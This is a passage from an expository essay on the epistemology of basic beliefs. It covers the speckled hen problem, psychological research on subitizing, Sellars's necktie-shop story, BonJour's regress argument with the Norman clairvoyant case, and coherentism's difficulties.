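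This answers the objection about words, but not the case of a man who misclassifies the appearance itself. Suppose a wall appears very pale cream to him, but he thinks it appears white because he has not noticed the difference. He knows English, so his mistake is not like the Frenchman's.

Even so, Reichenbach's conclusion does not follow. The man needed past experience to learn to recognise white, but that does not mean he now uses beliefs about the past as evidence. A woman who has learned over many years to recognise her sister's voice on the telephone can be justified in believing that her sister is speaking without recalling any earlier conversation. So a report can be noncomparative in the sense Chisholm needed, with no other belief supporting it, and still depend on an ability that sometimes fails.

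Reichenbach's worry about emptiness is more serious. The man could avoid nearly all risk of error by thinking only "I am appeared to in *this* way", with "this" pointing at his present experience. But Sosa and others have doubted that such a thought has much content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description* adds that the man could have the thought only while the experience lasts, so it is hard to see how it could support any other belief. David Chalmers has suggested that people keep a concept of what an experience was like after it ends. With such a concept the man can think that white things normally look like this, but he can also apply it wrongly. Chisholm wanted reports that are both certain and useful, and these aims are in tension. Sellars made a more radical claim, that nobody can have even the concept of looking green without knowing a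 good deal about green things, and the coherentists built on it.

### Forty-eight speckles

The most troublesome example for Chisholm's kind of view came from Gilbert Ryle, who put it to A. J. Ayer, a defender of sense-data. Suppose a woman glances at a speckled hen in good light, and the side facing her has 48 speckles. On the sense-datum theory, she has a speckled sense-datum and cannot be wrong about its properties. So it seems she should be able to say it has 48 speckles. She could do this if there were two or three speckles, but with 48 she would be guessing.

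Ayer answered in 1940 that the viewer's sense-datum has many speckles but no definite number, so she has missed nothing. Chisholm attacked this answer in *Mind* in October 1942. If Ayer means that the statement "the sense-datum has 48 speckles" is neither true nor false, he must give up the law of excluded middle. If he means that the statement is false, and so is the corresponding statement for every other number, he is like someone who predicts that the war will be won in 1943 but not in any month of 1943.

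Chisholm also denied that the trouble comes from speckles she fails to notice. He said the more serious difficulty is that "we are unable to make a reliable judgment about what we do notice" (quoted in Futility Closet, *Certainty*, 2024). He added that every possible solution seemed to have serious consequences for the theory of empirical knowledge.

Fantl and Howell (2003), in *Sensations, Swatches, and Speckled Hens*, listed four possible conclusions:

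- There is no image in the woman's mind.
- There is an image with a definite number of speckles, and she can be wrong about it.
- There is an image with no definite number.
- The image changes, perhaps while she is counting.

They argued that the woman can be wrong about her image of the hen. Supposing that the image is vague does not save the idea that people cannot be mistaken about their images. The hen seems to her to have a definite number of speckles, so if the image has no definite number, she is mistaken about it. Supposing that the image changes does not help either, because she did not know how many speckles there were at the first moment, before she began to count. They also observed that people count in order to find something out, and can do it well or badly. If the woman had complete knowledge of her image, she would have nothing to find out by counting.

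In *The Indeterminacy of Sense Datum*, Attar presents sense-datum theorists with a dilemma. If the sense-datum is definite, it has properties that the person is not aware of, which conflicts with the main reason for believing in sense-data. If it is indefinite, the theorist has mistaken a gap in the person's knowledge for a gap in the sense-datum itself.

Chisholm's later theory gives him a reply to the problem that he did not have in 1942. If the woman is only sensing in a certain manner, there is no speckled object in her mind, and so nothing whose speckles must have a number. A witness can testify that a hen had many speckles without saying how many. Perhaps a person can likewise sense many-speckledly without sensing 48-speckledly or 47-speckledly. But Ayer could have given the same reply if he had stopped treating appearances as objects, so it also removes Chisholm's objection to him.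 The reply also depends on experience being like testimony, when it might instead be like running, which is always done at some definite speed.

Recent work on vision supports the comparison with testimony. In *Visual indeterminacy and the puzzle of the speckled hen*, Munton traces the puzzle to the assumption that we see a thing's general properties only by seeing its specific ones, as we would in a picture. She argues that vision begins in uncertainty and regularly picks up general information without the specifics. The woman may therefore see that the hen is covered in speckles without her experience including any particular number of them.

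How much a person sees also depends on the distance. Michael Tye holds that the woman sees all the speckles but not each of them. Fred Dretske holds that she sees each one and simply is not aware of how many there are. Nanay (2009), in *How speckled is the hen?*, thinks that each is right about some cases, and uses a flock of geese to show it:

| Distance of the flock | Does the person see all the geese? | Each goose? | How many there are? |
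|---|---|---|---|
| So far off that it looks like a dark cloud | No | No | No |
| Nearer, so that the geese look like dots too small to follow | Yes | No | No |
| Near enough to follow any one of them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Very close, with only five geese | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The puzzle arises only in the two middle cases. When the flock is near enough for the person to follow any goose, the explanation cannot be that some geese went unnoticed, as Chisholm had said of the speckles.

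### Simple characteristics

Chisholm concluded that only some reports of appearance are basic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, he limited these to reports of simple characteristics, such as colours, tastes, sounds and plain shapes. If the woman believes that she seems to see a 48-speckled hen, that belief must be justified by others, including simpler beliefs about appearances, such as that there seem to be red speckles.

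Whether a characteristic is simple depends on the person. Most adults can tell a triangle from a square at a glance, but nobody can recognise a chiliagon, a figure with a thousand sides, without a long count. A small child fitting wooden blocks into holes may not recognise a triangle either. So appearing triangular can be simple for an adult but not for the child, though it may become simple for the child later. The encyclopedia's test is to ask what justifies the person in believing that something appears that way. If the answer has to mention evidence, such as the result of a count, the characteristic is not simple for that person. According to the encyclopedia, appearing to have five speckles or fewer is simple for most of us on this test.

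The test gives plausible results, but it does not explain why a report of three speckles needs no further evidence while a report of 48 does.

Colour appearances can raise difficulties too. Hilary Putnam described a row of a hundred cards running from white to deep pink, each very slightly pinker than the one before. Nobody can tell any card from its neighbour. Suppose a woman goes along the row, judging each time that the next card appears exactly the same shade as the one before it. If she were right every time, the first and last cards would appear the same to her, but they plainly do not.

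Frank Jackson and R. J. Pinkerton answered an earlier version of this argument by arguing that a card can look slightly different beside one neighbour than beside the other. Fantl and Howell accept that this is possible, but prefer to say that the viewer misses small differences in how the cards appear to her, as she would with a series of hens that had between 30 and 50 spots. If they are right, "this appears white" may be safe even though "this appears exactly the same shade as that" is not. Whether a report of colour or number is safe would then depend on how fine a distinction it requires.

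### Counting at a glance

Psychologists have measured how many things people can count at a glance. The economist and logician W. S. Jevons tested himself in 1871. Shawcross (2015) describes the experiment in *Jevons’es Data*. Jevons threw black beans towards a white paper box on a black tray, so that he could not know how many would fall in. As soon as the beans came to rest, he estimated the number without hesitation, and then counted them. He was never wrong about three or four beans, but he was wrong about five in 5 per cent of the throws. When there were six, he said six 120 times, five 7 times and seven 20 times, an error rate of about 18 per cent. He put his own limit at four.

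In 1949 psychologists named this quick numbering of a few things *subitizing*, from a Latin word for "sudden". Psychologists still disagree about how many things people can subitize. *Aging and Visual Counting*, an experiment on adults of different ages, shows how they find the limit by timing answers. Each extra dot added about 52 milliseconds to a younger adult's answer time for small groups of dots and about 359 milliseconds for larger groups, because people had begun to count. The change came at 3.4 dots for people aged 21 to 60 and at 3.1 for those aged 61 to 85.

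A natural explanation is that people estimate all numbers in the same way, but estimate small ones more accurately. The error in people's estimates is usually proportional to the number, which psychologists call Weber's law, so it is as easy to tell 10 dots from 20 as to tell 1 from 2. Revkin, Piazza and colleagues tested this explanation in *Does Subitizing Reflect Numerical Estimation?* If it were right, people who knew that they would see only multiples of ten, from 10 to 80 dots, should name 10, 20, 30 and 40 almost perfectly, as they do 1, 2, 3 and 4.

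Eighteen adults did both tasks. In each trial a group of dots appeared, a flickering pattern replaced it to prevent counting, and the person had one second to say the number aloud. The computer then showed the right answer to anyone who had made a mistake. The researchers varied the size and spacing of the dots, so that people could not judge by how much of the screen was black, and they discarded the first half of each session as training. Here are the results:

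| | 1 to 8 dots | 10 to 80 dots |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 21% | 51% |
| Average time to answer | 588 milliseconds | 737 milliseconds |
| Where mistakes became common | from 5 dots | already at 20 dots |

People made almost no mistakes with one to four dots, and the average limit was 4.38. Those who were better at judging which of two large groups had more dots were also better at naming most of the large numbers, but not the numbers from one to four. Revkin and colleagues concluded that people have a separate mechanism for very small groups. *Subitizing endures in sequential rather than simultaneous comparison tasks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a similar break when people compared two groups of dots shown one after the other. They made no errors with fewer than five dots, however close the two numbers were. With 6 to 32 dots, they made more errors the closer the numbers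 were.

Seeing a small number at a glance also takes time. In *Enumerating the forest before the trees*, to get the number right three times in four, people needed to see one dot for 32 milliseconds, two for 73, three for 110 and four for 209. Rough estimates of large groups did not improve with longer viewing.

These experiments suggest that the encyclopedia's figure of five is slightly too high, and that seeing three speckles uses a different ability from guessing at 48. But they measure whether people are right about the number of dots on a screen, while Chisholm's basic reports are about how things appear.

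The number of things a person sees can differ from the number there appear to be. *Origins of Mathematical Intuitions*, a chapter on our sense of number, describes a demonstration in which a person stares for 30 seconds at a point with 10 dots on its left and 100 on its right, then looks at a new display with 40 dots on each side. The expected result is a strong impression that there are more dots on the left. Someone who then reports that the left side appears to have more dots is right about the appearance, even though the sides have the same number. So if the woman glances at the hen and says that it appears to have about 40 speckles, her report of how it appears may be true, but the problem remains if she says that she has no idea.

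The experiments cannot settle whether the participants who gave the right numbers were justified. Someone who thinks they were, because people are rarely wrong about three dots, is adding the philosophical claim that reliability is part of what justifies a belief. Ernest Sosa made this claim when he returned to the speckled hen in 2003.

### Sosa's challenge

Sosa was arguing against Laurence BonJour and Richard Fumerton, who held that *acquaintance* justifies our basic beliefs. Acquaintance, in Bertrand Russell's sense, is direct awareness of something without any judgement about it. On Fumerton's version, a woman is justified in thinking that she is in pain when she is acquainted with her pain, with her thought that she is in pain, and with the match between them. BonJour's version is similar, except that he takes the awareness to be part of the experience itself.

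Sosa compared two cases. In the first, a woman sees three speckles and believes that three speckles appear to her. In the second, she sees 48 and happens to believe, correctly, that 48 appear to her. Her belief fits her experience in both cases, but only the belief about three speckles is justified. So justification must require more than having an experience and a belief that fits it.

Chisholm can partly answer this with his 1982 definition of self-presenting properties, which people cannot fail to notice once they consider whether they have them. Suppose the woman does sense 48-speckledly. She can consider whether she does and have no opinion, so sensing 48-speckledly is not self-presenting, and Chisholm's rule does not make it certain for her.

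But the definition seems to exclude three speckles as well. People can number three things at a glance because of how human vision works, and we can imagine people whose limit is two. One of them might sense three-speckledly, consider whether he does, and be unable to tell. Then someone could fail to believe it, so by the definition the property is not self-presenting for us either. Chisholm could reply that three speckles do not appear to such a man, only several. But then how things appear to a person would depend on what that person can judge. Fantl and Howell quote Daniel Dennett, who holds that there is no seeming beyond judging that something is so. Chisholm could not accept this, because he wanted the appearance to justify the judgement.

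Defenders of acquaintance have looked for a further condition that the woman meets with three speckles but not with 48. BonJour proposes attention. She may be dimly conscious of everything in her experience, but she attends to the fact that there are many speckles and not to the fact that there are 48. *Modulating Attentional Load Affects Numerosity Estimation* (2008) gives this some support. When people's attention was taken away from the dots, they became much less accurate even with small groups, so attention matters for three speckles too. But the people who tried to say how many dots they saw, from 10 to 80, were attending to the number as hard as they could, and they were still wrong half the time. If BonJour says that they were attending to the dots but not to their number, then "attending to the number" seems to mean little more than being able to tell what it is.

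In *Speckled hens and objects of acquaintance*, Fumerton defended his theory by distinguishing what a person is acquainted with from what is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is aware that a car is dark but not of its exact shade. Likewise, the woman might be acquainted with the fact that many speckles appear to her but not with the fact that 48 do. Even if she were acquainted with that fact, she might not be aware that it matches her thought, as she would be with three speckles. Ted Poston in 2007 and Peter Markie in 2009 again raised the hen as an objection to theories of this kind.

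Richard Feldman argued that the difference lies in the woman's concepts. On his view, we have *phenomenal concepts*, which we apply just by how something looks, for colours and perhaps for a few shapes and small numbers. Most of us have no such concept of being 48-speckled. We understand "48" by its place in the series of numbers, as the number after 47, and nothing looks to us like the number after 47. So the woman's thought that 48 speckles appear to her uses a concept that isn't phenomenal, and experience alone can't justify it.

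Feldman's answer, which adds what the encyclopedia's test left out, is that appearing white and appearing three-speckled are simple characteristics for a person who has phenomenal concepts of them. A child may gain a phenomenal concept of triangles by learning to recognise them. But to have a phenomenal concept of three speckles, a person must presumably be able to tell three from two or four just by looking. Because this is an ability to get the number right, Sosa can maintain his claim that the ability helps to justify the belief.

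A foundationalist can accept this. The woman's belief that three speckles appear to her would still be basic, because it would depend on her experience and on an ability, but not on any other belief. It is harder to see how every such belief could have Chisholm's highest grade. The ability seems to become less reliable gradually as the number grows, as Jevons's did between four and six beans, so a person may sometimes be wrong even about a number that looks simple.

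## The necktie shop: the coherentist case against basic beliefs

Chisholm thought that questions about justification can stop at "this appears white". Sellars thought that nobody could believe this without already knowing a good deal about the colours of real objects, and he explained why with a story in his 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind".

John sells neckties. He has learned the colour words in the usual way, but he has never looked at anything in an unusual light. When he goes through his stock he says "This is red" or "That is green", and anyone with him agrees. Then electric light comes in, and John is the last of his neighbours to install it. Soon afterwards Jim comes to buy a tie, and John shows him a green one. Jim says that it isn't green and takes John outside, where they both see that it is blue. John suggests that the tie was green in the shop and is blue now.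 Jim reminds him that ties don't change colour just by moving from place to place. John wonders whether electricity changes their colour, but admits that this would be an odd sort of change.

The next time someone asks about a tie like this under the electric light, John's first impulse is to say that it is green. He stops himself, remembers what happened, and says that it is blue. He has worked this out rather than *seen* it. Yet his experience is just like seeing that a tie is green. At first he has no words for this experience, but eventually he learns to say, "It looks green."

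### What John has to know

John learns what colours things have before he learns how they look. Many philosophers have supposed that children learn these in the reverse order, working out the colours of things from how they look. On Sellars's account, when John sees that a tie is green, his experience includes the thought that it is green, and he endorses that thought. When he says that a tie looks green, he reports the same kind of experience without endorsing the thought. So he has to be able to think that things are green before he can think that they look green. If this is right, it also explains why it is so hard to correct people about how things look to them, since John has withheld the one claim about the tie that Jim could have corrected.

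John also has to know which light shows colours correctly. This seems to make colour concepts impossible to acquire, because to learn about light he would already have to notice the colours of things. Sellars answered that a child gradually picks up the habit of saying "green" in front of green things, long before she thinks about colour. In an important sense, he thought, she has no concept of green until she has many related concepts.

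A foundationalist can accept all of this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentism in Epistemology*, the thesis that concepts come in packages does not settle when a belief is justified. A thirsty woman needs some idea of drinking to believe that she is thirsty, but she does not need beliefs about drinking to justify that belief. Similarly, John may need the concept of being green to think that a tie looks green, but need no beliefs about green things to justify that thought.

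Sellars therefore needed a second argument, about knowledge. In daylight John looks at a tie and says "This is green" without inferring it from anything. Unlike sentences such as "2 + 2 = 4", which are credible whenever anyone uses them, "This is green" is credible only on particular occasions, so its authority must come from how John came to say it. Suppose he has a habit of saying it when he looks at green things in good light, and seldom says it otherwise. Then anyone who hears him can infer that something green is there. But we can also infer the temperature from a thermometer, and a thermometer has no knowledge, so Sellars concluded that John must recognise the authority of his own remark. He has to know that when people say "This is green" in conditions that are standard for seeing colours, something green is usually in front of them.

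If John must know that his colour reports are reliable in order to know that a tie is green, he cannot know any fact by looking unless he also knows some general truths. Traditional empiricists thought that people learn general truths from particular observations, so the requirement seems to start a regress. To know that his reports are reliable, John must apparently have observed many earlier cases, and each of those observations would require the same knowledge.

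Sellars replied that John needs the evidence now, but need not have known it when he gathered it. He can now remember many occasions when he said "green" with a green tie in front of him, although on the earliest he was only following a habit. Similarly, a woman may remember a bird she heard as a child and know now that it was a nightingale, although she didn't know it then.

This stops the regress from running back through John's life, but it leaves a circle in what he knows today. He trusts his reports because of the cases he remembers, and he can trust his memories of green ties only if he was generally right about green. Sellars accepted something like this. He saw some point in picturing knowledge as resting on observation reports, because our other beliefs depend on these reports in a way that the reports do not depend on them. But he thought the reports also rest on general knowledge,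 in another way, and that the word "foundation" hides this. He rejected both the picture of an elephant standing on a tortoise, which leaves us asking what supports the tortoise, and the picture of a serpent with its tail in its mouth, which leaves us asking where the serpent begins. He thought empirical knowledge was rational because it corrects itself and "can put any claim in jeopardy, though not all at once."

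McDowell (2019), in *Why is Sellars's essay called "Empiricism and the philosophy of mind"?*, stresses that Sellars was attacking traditional empiricism, which holds that experience gives people knowledge that presupposes no other empirical knowledge. He was not attacking every view on which knowledge comes from experience.

John's belief that the tie is green could still be basic if his general knowledge must accompany the belief but does not help justify it. Sosa makes a comparison in *The Raft and the Pyramid* (1980). A man is justified in believing that he is in pain only if he is also justified in believing that someone is in pain, but the second belief does not support the first. John's knowledge that his reports are reliable might be required in the same way. Sellars argued that John must recognise the authority of his report. To refute foundationalism, he also needed the claim that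 the report gets its authority partly from this recognition, and his argument for that claim is less clear.

### BonJour's argument

Laurence BonJour made that further claim and gave a general argument for it. He suspected that the argument was already in Sellars's essay, but found it hard to be sure. *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?* (BonJour 1978) begins with the regress of justification. BonJour found the case against the rival options persuasive at first sight, but pointed out that an argument by elimination proves nothing until we examine the remaining option. Chisholm had compared basic beliefs to the Prime Mover, and BonJour asked how a belief could pass on justification that it had not received from anything.

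He thought that justification of the kind knowledge requires is tied to truth. A person who wants true beliefs has no reason to prefer justified ones unless they are more likely to be true. So if some beliefs are basic, they must have a feature that makes them likely to be true. He restated the argument in a book, *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), and combining the two versions gives these steps:

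1. Suppose that a person has a basic empirical belief. It is justified, and its justification does not depend on any other empirical belief.
2. If the belief is justified, it has some feature that makes it likely to be true.
3. For the belief to be justified *for this person*, the person must possess that reason for thinking it true.
4. To possess the reason, the person must be justified in believing that the belief has the feature, and also that beliefs with the feature are likely to be true.
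5. Nobody can know both of these things by pure thought, so at least one of them is an empirical belief.
6. The justification of the supposedly basic belief therefore depends on another empirical belief, and it is not basic after all.

Suppose a man believes that he believes that Socrates is mortal. The feature might be that his belief reports his own present state of mind. According to step 4, he is justified only if he is justified in thinking both that it is such a report and that such reports are nearly always true. The first of these is a belief about what he is thinking now, and he cannot have worked it out by pure thought.

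The argument does not rely on certainty, so it applies to modest foundationalists as much as to Descartes. BonJour also aimed it at philosophers who hold that basic beliefs have only a little justification of their own and get the rest from coherence. He exempted truths of reason, and thought that foundationalism about those might be unavoidable, so the argument does not apply to the girl's belief that all squares are rectangles.

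Foundationalists who accept steps 2 and 5 can deny step 3 and say that a person need not possess the reason, or deny step 4 and say that a person can possess it without any further beliefs. BonJour examined both replies.

### Norman the clairvoyant

The Australian philosopher David Armstrong denied that the person has to have the reason. In *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973) he held that a person can know something without inference if a law of nature connects the belief with the fact, so that anyone in that state would have to be right. He compared such a person to a reliable thermometer. Such views are *externalist*, because they allow facts that the person knows nothing about to justify a belief. *Internalists* require the justifying facts to be accessible to the person.

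BonJour tested Armstrong's view in 1985 with people who are in fact reliable clairvoyants. Each of them believes, through clairvoyance, that the President is in New York, and each is right. Hauptli (2013), in *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge*, sets out the cases and the changes that BonJour offered the externalist in reply:

| Person | What the person has to go on | How an externalist can exclude the case |
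|---|---|---|
| Samantha | Good evidence that the President is somewhere else | Require that she has no good reason to think the belief false |
| Casper | Many past tests that failed to confirm his power | Require that he has no good reason to think such beliefs unreliable |
| Maud | A mass of evidence from her friends that nobody has such powers | The same requirement |
| Norman | No evidence for or against his power, or about where the President is | None of these requirements excludes him |

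Norman satisfies even the improved version of Armstrong's theory. BonJour still thought him irresponsible, because from Norman's own point of view it is an accident that his belief is true. Someone who knew about Norman's gift could use him to locate the President, but Norman himself cannot do that. BonJour also imagined that Norman believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and has to bet on one of the two beliefs. It would be rational for him to choose the belief about the Attorney General, even though his clairvoyance is completely reliable.

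Many readers agree that Norman is not justified. The question is what general lesson follows. Robert Fogelin replied with an ordinary example, which Hauptli quotes. Most people can tell without looking when their legs are slightly parted, but have no idea how. Many think there are only five senses, which leaves out the one they are using. They have never reflected critically on beliefs from this source, yet nobody calls them irresponsible.

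BonJour could answer that adults have years of evidence that they are right about their own limbs, but that answer doesn't cover a small child who knows that her hand is behind her back. Norman's case may be persuasive because a grown man ought to find it odd that he suddenly has an opinion about the President's whereabouts. That reason doesn't extend to the child, since there is nothing odd about knowing where one's hand is. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, also rejects the arguments against externalism, because they depend on a highly questionable conception of rationality and responsibility.

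Chisholm would have sided with BonJour about Norman, because he held that people should trust a source only if they have grounds for thinking it reliable. But he could distinguish his own example, in which a man reports that he believes that Socrates is mortal. That man is in the very state he reports, and Chisholm thought such states present themselves, whereas Norman has no access to the President's being in New York apart from his belief. This amounts to denying step 4 of BonJour's argument.

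### Causes and reasons

BonJour was arguing here against Anthony Quinton, who held that a person can be directly aware of an ordinary fact, such as that a book is red, and that this awareness justifies the belief. BonJour distinguished the awareness from both the fact and the belief. He argued that if the awareness includes the thought that the book is red, it can support the belief, but that thought needs justification as much as the belief does. Without that thought, the awareness needs no justification, but it is hard to see how it gives the person any reason to think that the book is red. Sellars made a similar point in 1975 about the man who cites his own belief.

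A defender of basic beliefs might propose a state enough like a belief to justify other beliefs but different enough to need no justification itself. BonJour compared this to ending a regress of causes by inventing "semi-events" that can cause other events but need no cause. He thought a state can justify a belief for the same reason that it can need justification, which is that it represents something as being so. He admitted that people find it natural to think of the mind as an eye looking straight at its objects, but he thought the metaphor far too simple to rely on so heavily.

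In 1983 the American philosopher Donald Davidson stated the coherentist's claim briefly: "nothing can count as a reason for holding a belief except another belief." He accepted that the senses cause beliefs. When Jim takes John outside, the light from the tie affects John's eyes, and he comes to believe that it is blue. But Davidson thought that a sensation cannot be true or false, and so cannot stand in any logical relation to a belief. In his view, John's sensation explains why he has the belief but does not give him a reason for it.

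Davidson denied that experience can justify beliefs, so he needed another explanation of why our beliefs are not all wrong together. He argued that to understand a stranger whose language we do not know, we have to assume that she is mostly right about what is around her, since otherwise we could not tell what her words are about. He concluded that most of anybody's beliefs must be true, so any belief that coheres with most of the others has something in its favour. He called this a coherence theory of truth and knowledge, a title he said in 1987 he would no longer use. Brons (2016) argues in *Putnam and Davidson on Coherence, Truth, and Justification* that it is better read as a theory of justification, if it is a coherence theory at all.

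Even if his argument is sound, it does not distinguish between particular beliefs. Suppose one customer believes a tie is blue because he sees it in daylight, and another believes it because he has a hunch. Both beliefs may fit equally well with everything else the customers believe, yet only the first looks justified, and the obvious difference is that it is based on visual experience.

An experience that causes a belief might also justify it. Seeing a blue tie can cause John's belief and also be related to it in other ways, for example by being the sort of experience that blue things normally give. Sosa compared this with ethics. People may be justified in keeping up a practice because it reduces suffering. The reduction in suffering is neither a belief nor an intention, yet it justifies their intentions. Sosa thought that an experience of red might similarly help to justify the belief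 that something red is there. He suggested that critics who rule this out assume that one belief can justify another only in the way an argument's premises support its conclusion.

### Being justified and showing that one is

Alston thought that arguments like BonJour's conflate the state of being justified in believing something with the activity of justifying it by giving reasons. Someone who wants to show that a belief is justified must identify the feature that makes it so and argue that beliefs with that feature are likely to be true. But it does not follow that a person must do all this to *be* justified, any more than a person must be able to prove she is healthy in order to be healthy.

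This distinction bears on Chisholm too, because his method was to ask people for their reasons. The man with the key found out what justified his belief by answering his friend's questions. But his answers could only reveal reasons he already had, and a belief might be justified by something the believer could not state in conversation.

BonJour could reply that he did not require anyone to go through an argument. It was enough, he wrote, for the inference to be available to the person if someone questioned the belief. So the disagreement is about whether an ordinary believer must have such an argument available at all. Alston approached the same issue in 1980 by asking whether Chisholm's system could satisfy a demand of this sort. He looked for the general requirement behind Chisholm's view that a source's being reliable is not enough without grounds for trusting it, and considered two versions:

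- Only a person's knowledge, or justified belief, about some other fact can justify a belief.
- Any fact can justify a belief, provided that the person knows, or is justified in believing, that the fact obtains and that it makes the belief likely to be true.

Chisholm cannot accept the first version, because it would leave him with no self-presenting propositions. The second looks more promising. When the man believes that Socrates is mortal, the fact that he believes it justifies him in thinking that he does, and by Chisholm's definition that fact is evident to him.

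But Chisholm's rules about the senses do not fit the second version. Under one of them, if a woman believes, without ground for doubt, that she perceives something to be red, then it is evident to her that she does. "Without ground for doubt" means that nothing acceptable to her, alone or in combination, tends to confirm that she is wrong. She could easily meet this condition without being justified in thinking that she did, since that would require her to survey everything acceptable to her. Other rules apply when a set of a person's beliefs support one another, and Alston noted that a person could have such a set without realising it, or without even having the concept of support.

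Chisholm's own rules are therefore open to the objection he made against reliable sources. Alston concluded that it is self-defeating to let only known facts justify beliefs, because almost every plausible candidate would fail. If Alston is right, Chisholm has to give up either his complaint about reliable sources or most of his rules. Without the complaint, he can no longer reject Armstrong's view on the ground that the believer doesn't know about the connection.

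Sosa showed that coherentists cannot safely make the demand either. BonJour says that a belief with a certain feature is justified only if the person is justified in believing that it has the feature and that most such beliefs are true. If the feature is membership of a coherent set of beliefs, John is justified in believing that the tie is blue only if he is justified in believing that this belief coheres with his others and that beliefs which cohere in this way are mostly true. According to the coherentist, those two further beliefs are justified because they cohere with his other beliefs, so the same demand applies again, in what Sosa called "a quicksand of endless depth".

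He thought that the demand fails for a more general reason. If two cars are physically identical, one cannot be a good car and the other a bad one. Similarly, if two people are exactly alike in their beliefs, their experiences and how they came by them, one cannot be justified in believing something while the other is not. So some set of facts that are not about justification must be enough to make a belief justified. Anyone who always adds "and the person must be justified in believing that these facts obtain" denies this. Coherentists need the claim as much as foundationalists do, since they too want to explain justification in other terms, in their case the relations among a person's beliefs.

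Sosa's argument refutes the demand if the demand applies to every belief. A coherentist might apply it only to beliefs about the world, and exempt beliefs about what coheres with what. But then the coherentist has to explain why "I believe that Socrates is mortal" cannot be exempt instead.

### Acquaintance as a way of having a reason

Fumerton answered BonJour but kept the demand that people possess the reasons for their beliefs. On his theory, a woman in pain possesses her reason by being acquainted with the pain, the thought that she is in pain, and the match between them. Acquaintance is a relation, and like a sensation it is neither true nor false, so the question of what justifies it doesn't arise. Yet she differs from Norman, because both the pain that makes her thought true and the match between them are present to her. Fumerton held that this gives her all the assurance she could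 want.

Michael Bergmann, the critic of Klein's infinitism, posed a dilemma for any theory that requires a person to be aware of what justifies their belief. If this awareness includes taking the thing to count in favour of the belief, the woman needs a further justified thought, and the regress returns. If it does not, she could be aware of the pain, the thought and the match without seeing any of them as relevant to whether she should believe that she is in pain. From her point of view, her belief would then be as much an accident as Norman's.

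Fumerton can accept the second option and say that nobody acquainted with the match could be in that position. This is plausible for pain, but it depends on acquaintance with a match being more than the pain and the thought occurring together. The regress argument is unlikely to convince philosophers who do not find such a relation in their own experience.

### The raft

Coherentists often borrow an image from Otto Neurath, a logical empiricist of the Vienna Circle. In Sosa's version, people must repair a raft while afloat. They can replace any plank as long as they stand on others. Sosa contrasts the raft with the foundationalist's pyramid, in which each level rests on the one below.

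The simplest objection is that coherentism allows people to argue in circles. Coherentists reply that justification does not pass from one belief to the next. On the strongest version, a belief is justified if and only if it belongs to a coherent system of beliefs. A weaker version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls necessity coherentism, makes belonging to such a system necessary but not sufficient. Alvin Plantinga, in a passage that Kvanvig quotes, suggested that it is more charitable to read the coherentist as treating every justified belief as basic. On this reading, a belief is justified by its fit with the person's other beliefs rather than by inheriting justification from particular premises.

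In 1985 BonJour worked out a version of coherentism meant to handle cases like John's. For him, a coherent system must be consistent, have many inferential connections between its parts, and leave few facts unexplained. Experience enters the system through what he called cognitively spontaneous beliefs, which occur to a person without any reasoning. When John looks at a tie in daylight, the belief that it is blue occurs to him in this way. He also believes that this belief arose spontaneously, that it is about the colour of a medium-sized object in good light, and that his beliefs of this kind are nearly always true. Together these give him an argument that the tie is blue. He did not infer the belief from this argument, but its justification depends on the argument.

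BonJour added that a system of beliefs can justify beliefs about the world only if it includes the belief that a reasonable variety of spontaneous beliefs are reliable. This was his answer to the worry that a system might be coherent but have nothing to do with the world. He argued that if a system stays coherent for a long time as new spontaneous beliefs are added, the best explanation is that it is largely true.

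Critics doubted that this was enough. Plantinga imagined a climber called Ric, sitting on a mountain ledge with beliefs that all fit together. A burst of cosmic radiation then fixes those beliefs, so that they no longer respond to experience. Hoping to cure him, a friend takes him to the opera. Ric sees the stage and hears the singing, and still believes that he is on the ledge. His beliefs are as coherent as before, but they are surely no longer justified. If a coherentist adds that beliefs must also respond to the world, then justification would depend on something besides how beliefs fit together, and Ric himself could not detect it.

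Sosa found the same problem in a more ordinary case. Suppose a man has a splitting headache and believes that he has one. Few of his other beliefs depend on this. Now suppose that he instead believes "I do not have a headache", that his beliefs "I am in pain" and "someone is in pain" change to match, and that everything else stays the same, including the headache. His new set of beliefs is as coherent as the old, but his belief that he has no headache would not be justified. Only the headache seems to explain the difference, and it is neither a belief nor a relation among beliefs.

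A coherentist might reply that nobody can be wrong about having a headache, so the second set is impossible. Sosa pointed out that this reply grants traditional foundationalists one of the doctrines coherentists most wanted to deny. The reply also doesn't cover other cases. Someone could look at an oblong table, believe that it is square, and adjust his beliefs about how its shape compares with the shapes of the paper and the window frame. He need not have any beliefs about how the table looks to him, so nothing in his system of beliefs has to conflict with the change.

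In *Coherentism Discomposed*, Haack (1992) considers the inability to let experience bear on justification a problem coherentism cannot overcome, and cites C. I. Lewis in support. Coherentists can give a role to *beliefs* about experience, as BonJour did. But when Sosa has a headache, the headache itself seems to justify him in believing that he has one, whether or not he has a theory about how reliable he is about his headaches.

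A further difficulty for coherentism is explaining how people find out what they believe. On BonJour's view, John must be able to possess the reason for any belief he is justified in holding. That reason is the belief's coherence with his system of beliefs, so he needs some grasp of what the system contains. But if his belief that he believes the tie is blue must also be justified by its coherence with the system, he has to know already what the system contains. Coherentists therefore need people to have justified beliefs about their own beliefs, with a justification that doesn't come from coherence. Chisholm had offered propositions about one's own beliefs as examples of the self-justifying.

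BonJour saw the problem in 1985 and responded with what he called the doxastic presumption (from the Greek word for belief). He held that we cannot ask whether our beliefs are justified without assuming that we have roughly the right idea of what we believe. He did not intend the presumption as a premise or claim that it was justified, and he accepted that a sceptic who questioned it would get no answer.

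### BonJour changes his mind

During the 1990s BonJour gave up coherentism for a traditional kind of foundationalism. Zalabardo observes that BonJour kept his old account of the regress problem and his opposition to externalism. He still thought Norman was unjustified. But he now thought his own theory did little better than Armstrong's, since the doxastic presumption left a person with no reason to think they had the beliefs on which everything else depended. He also came to think that coherence could not explain how experience contributes to justification.

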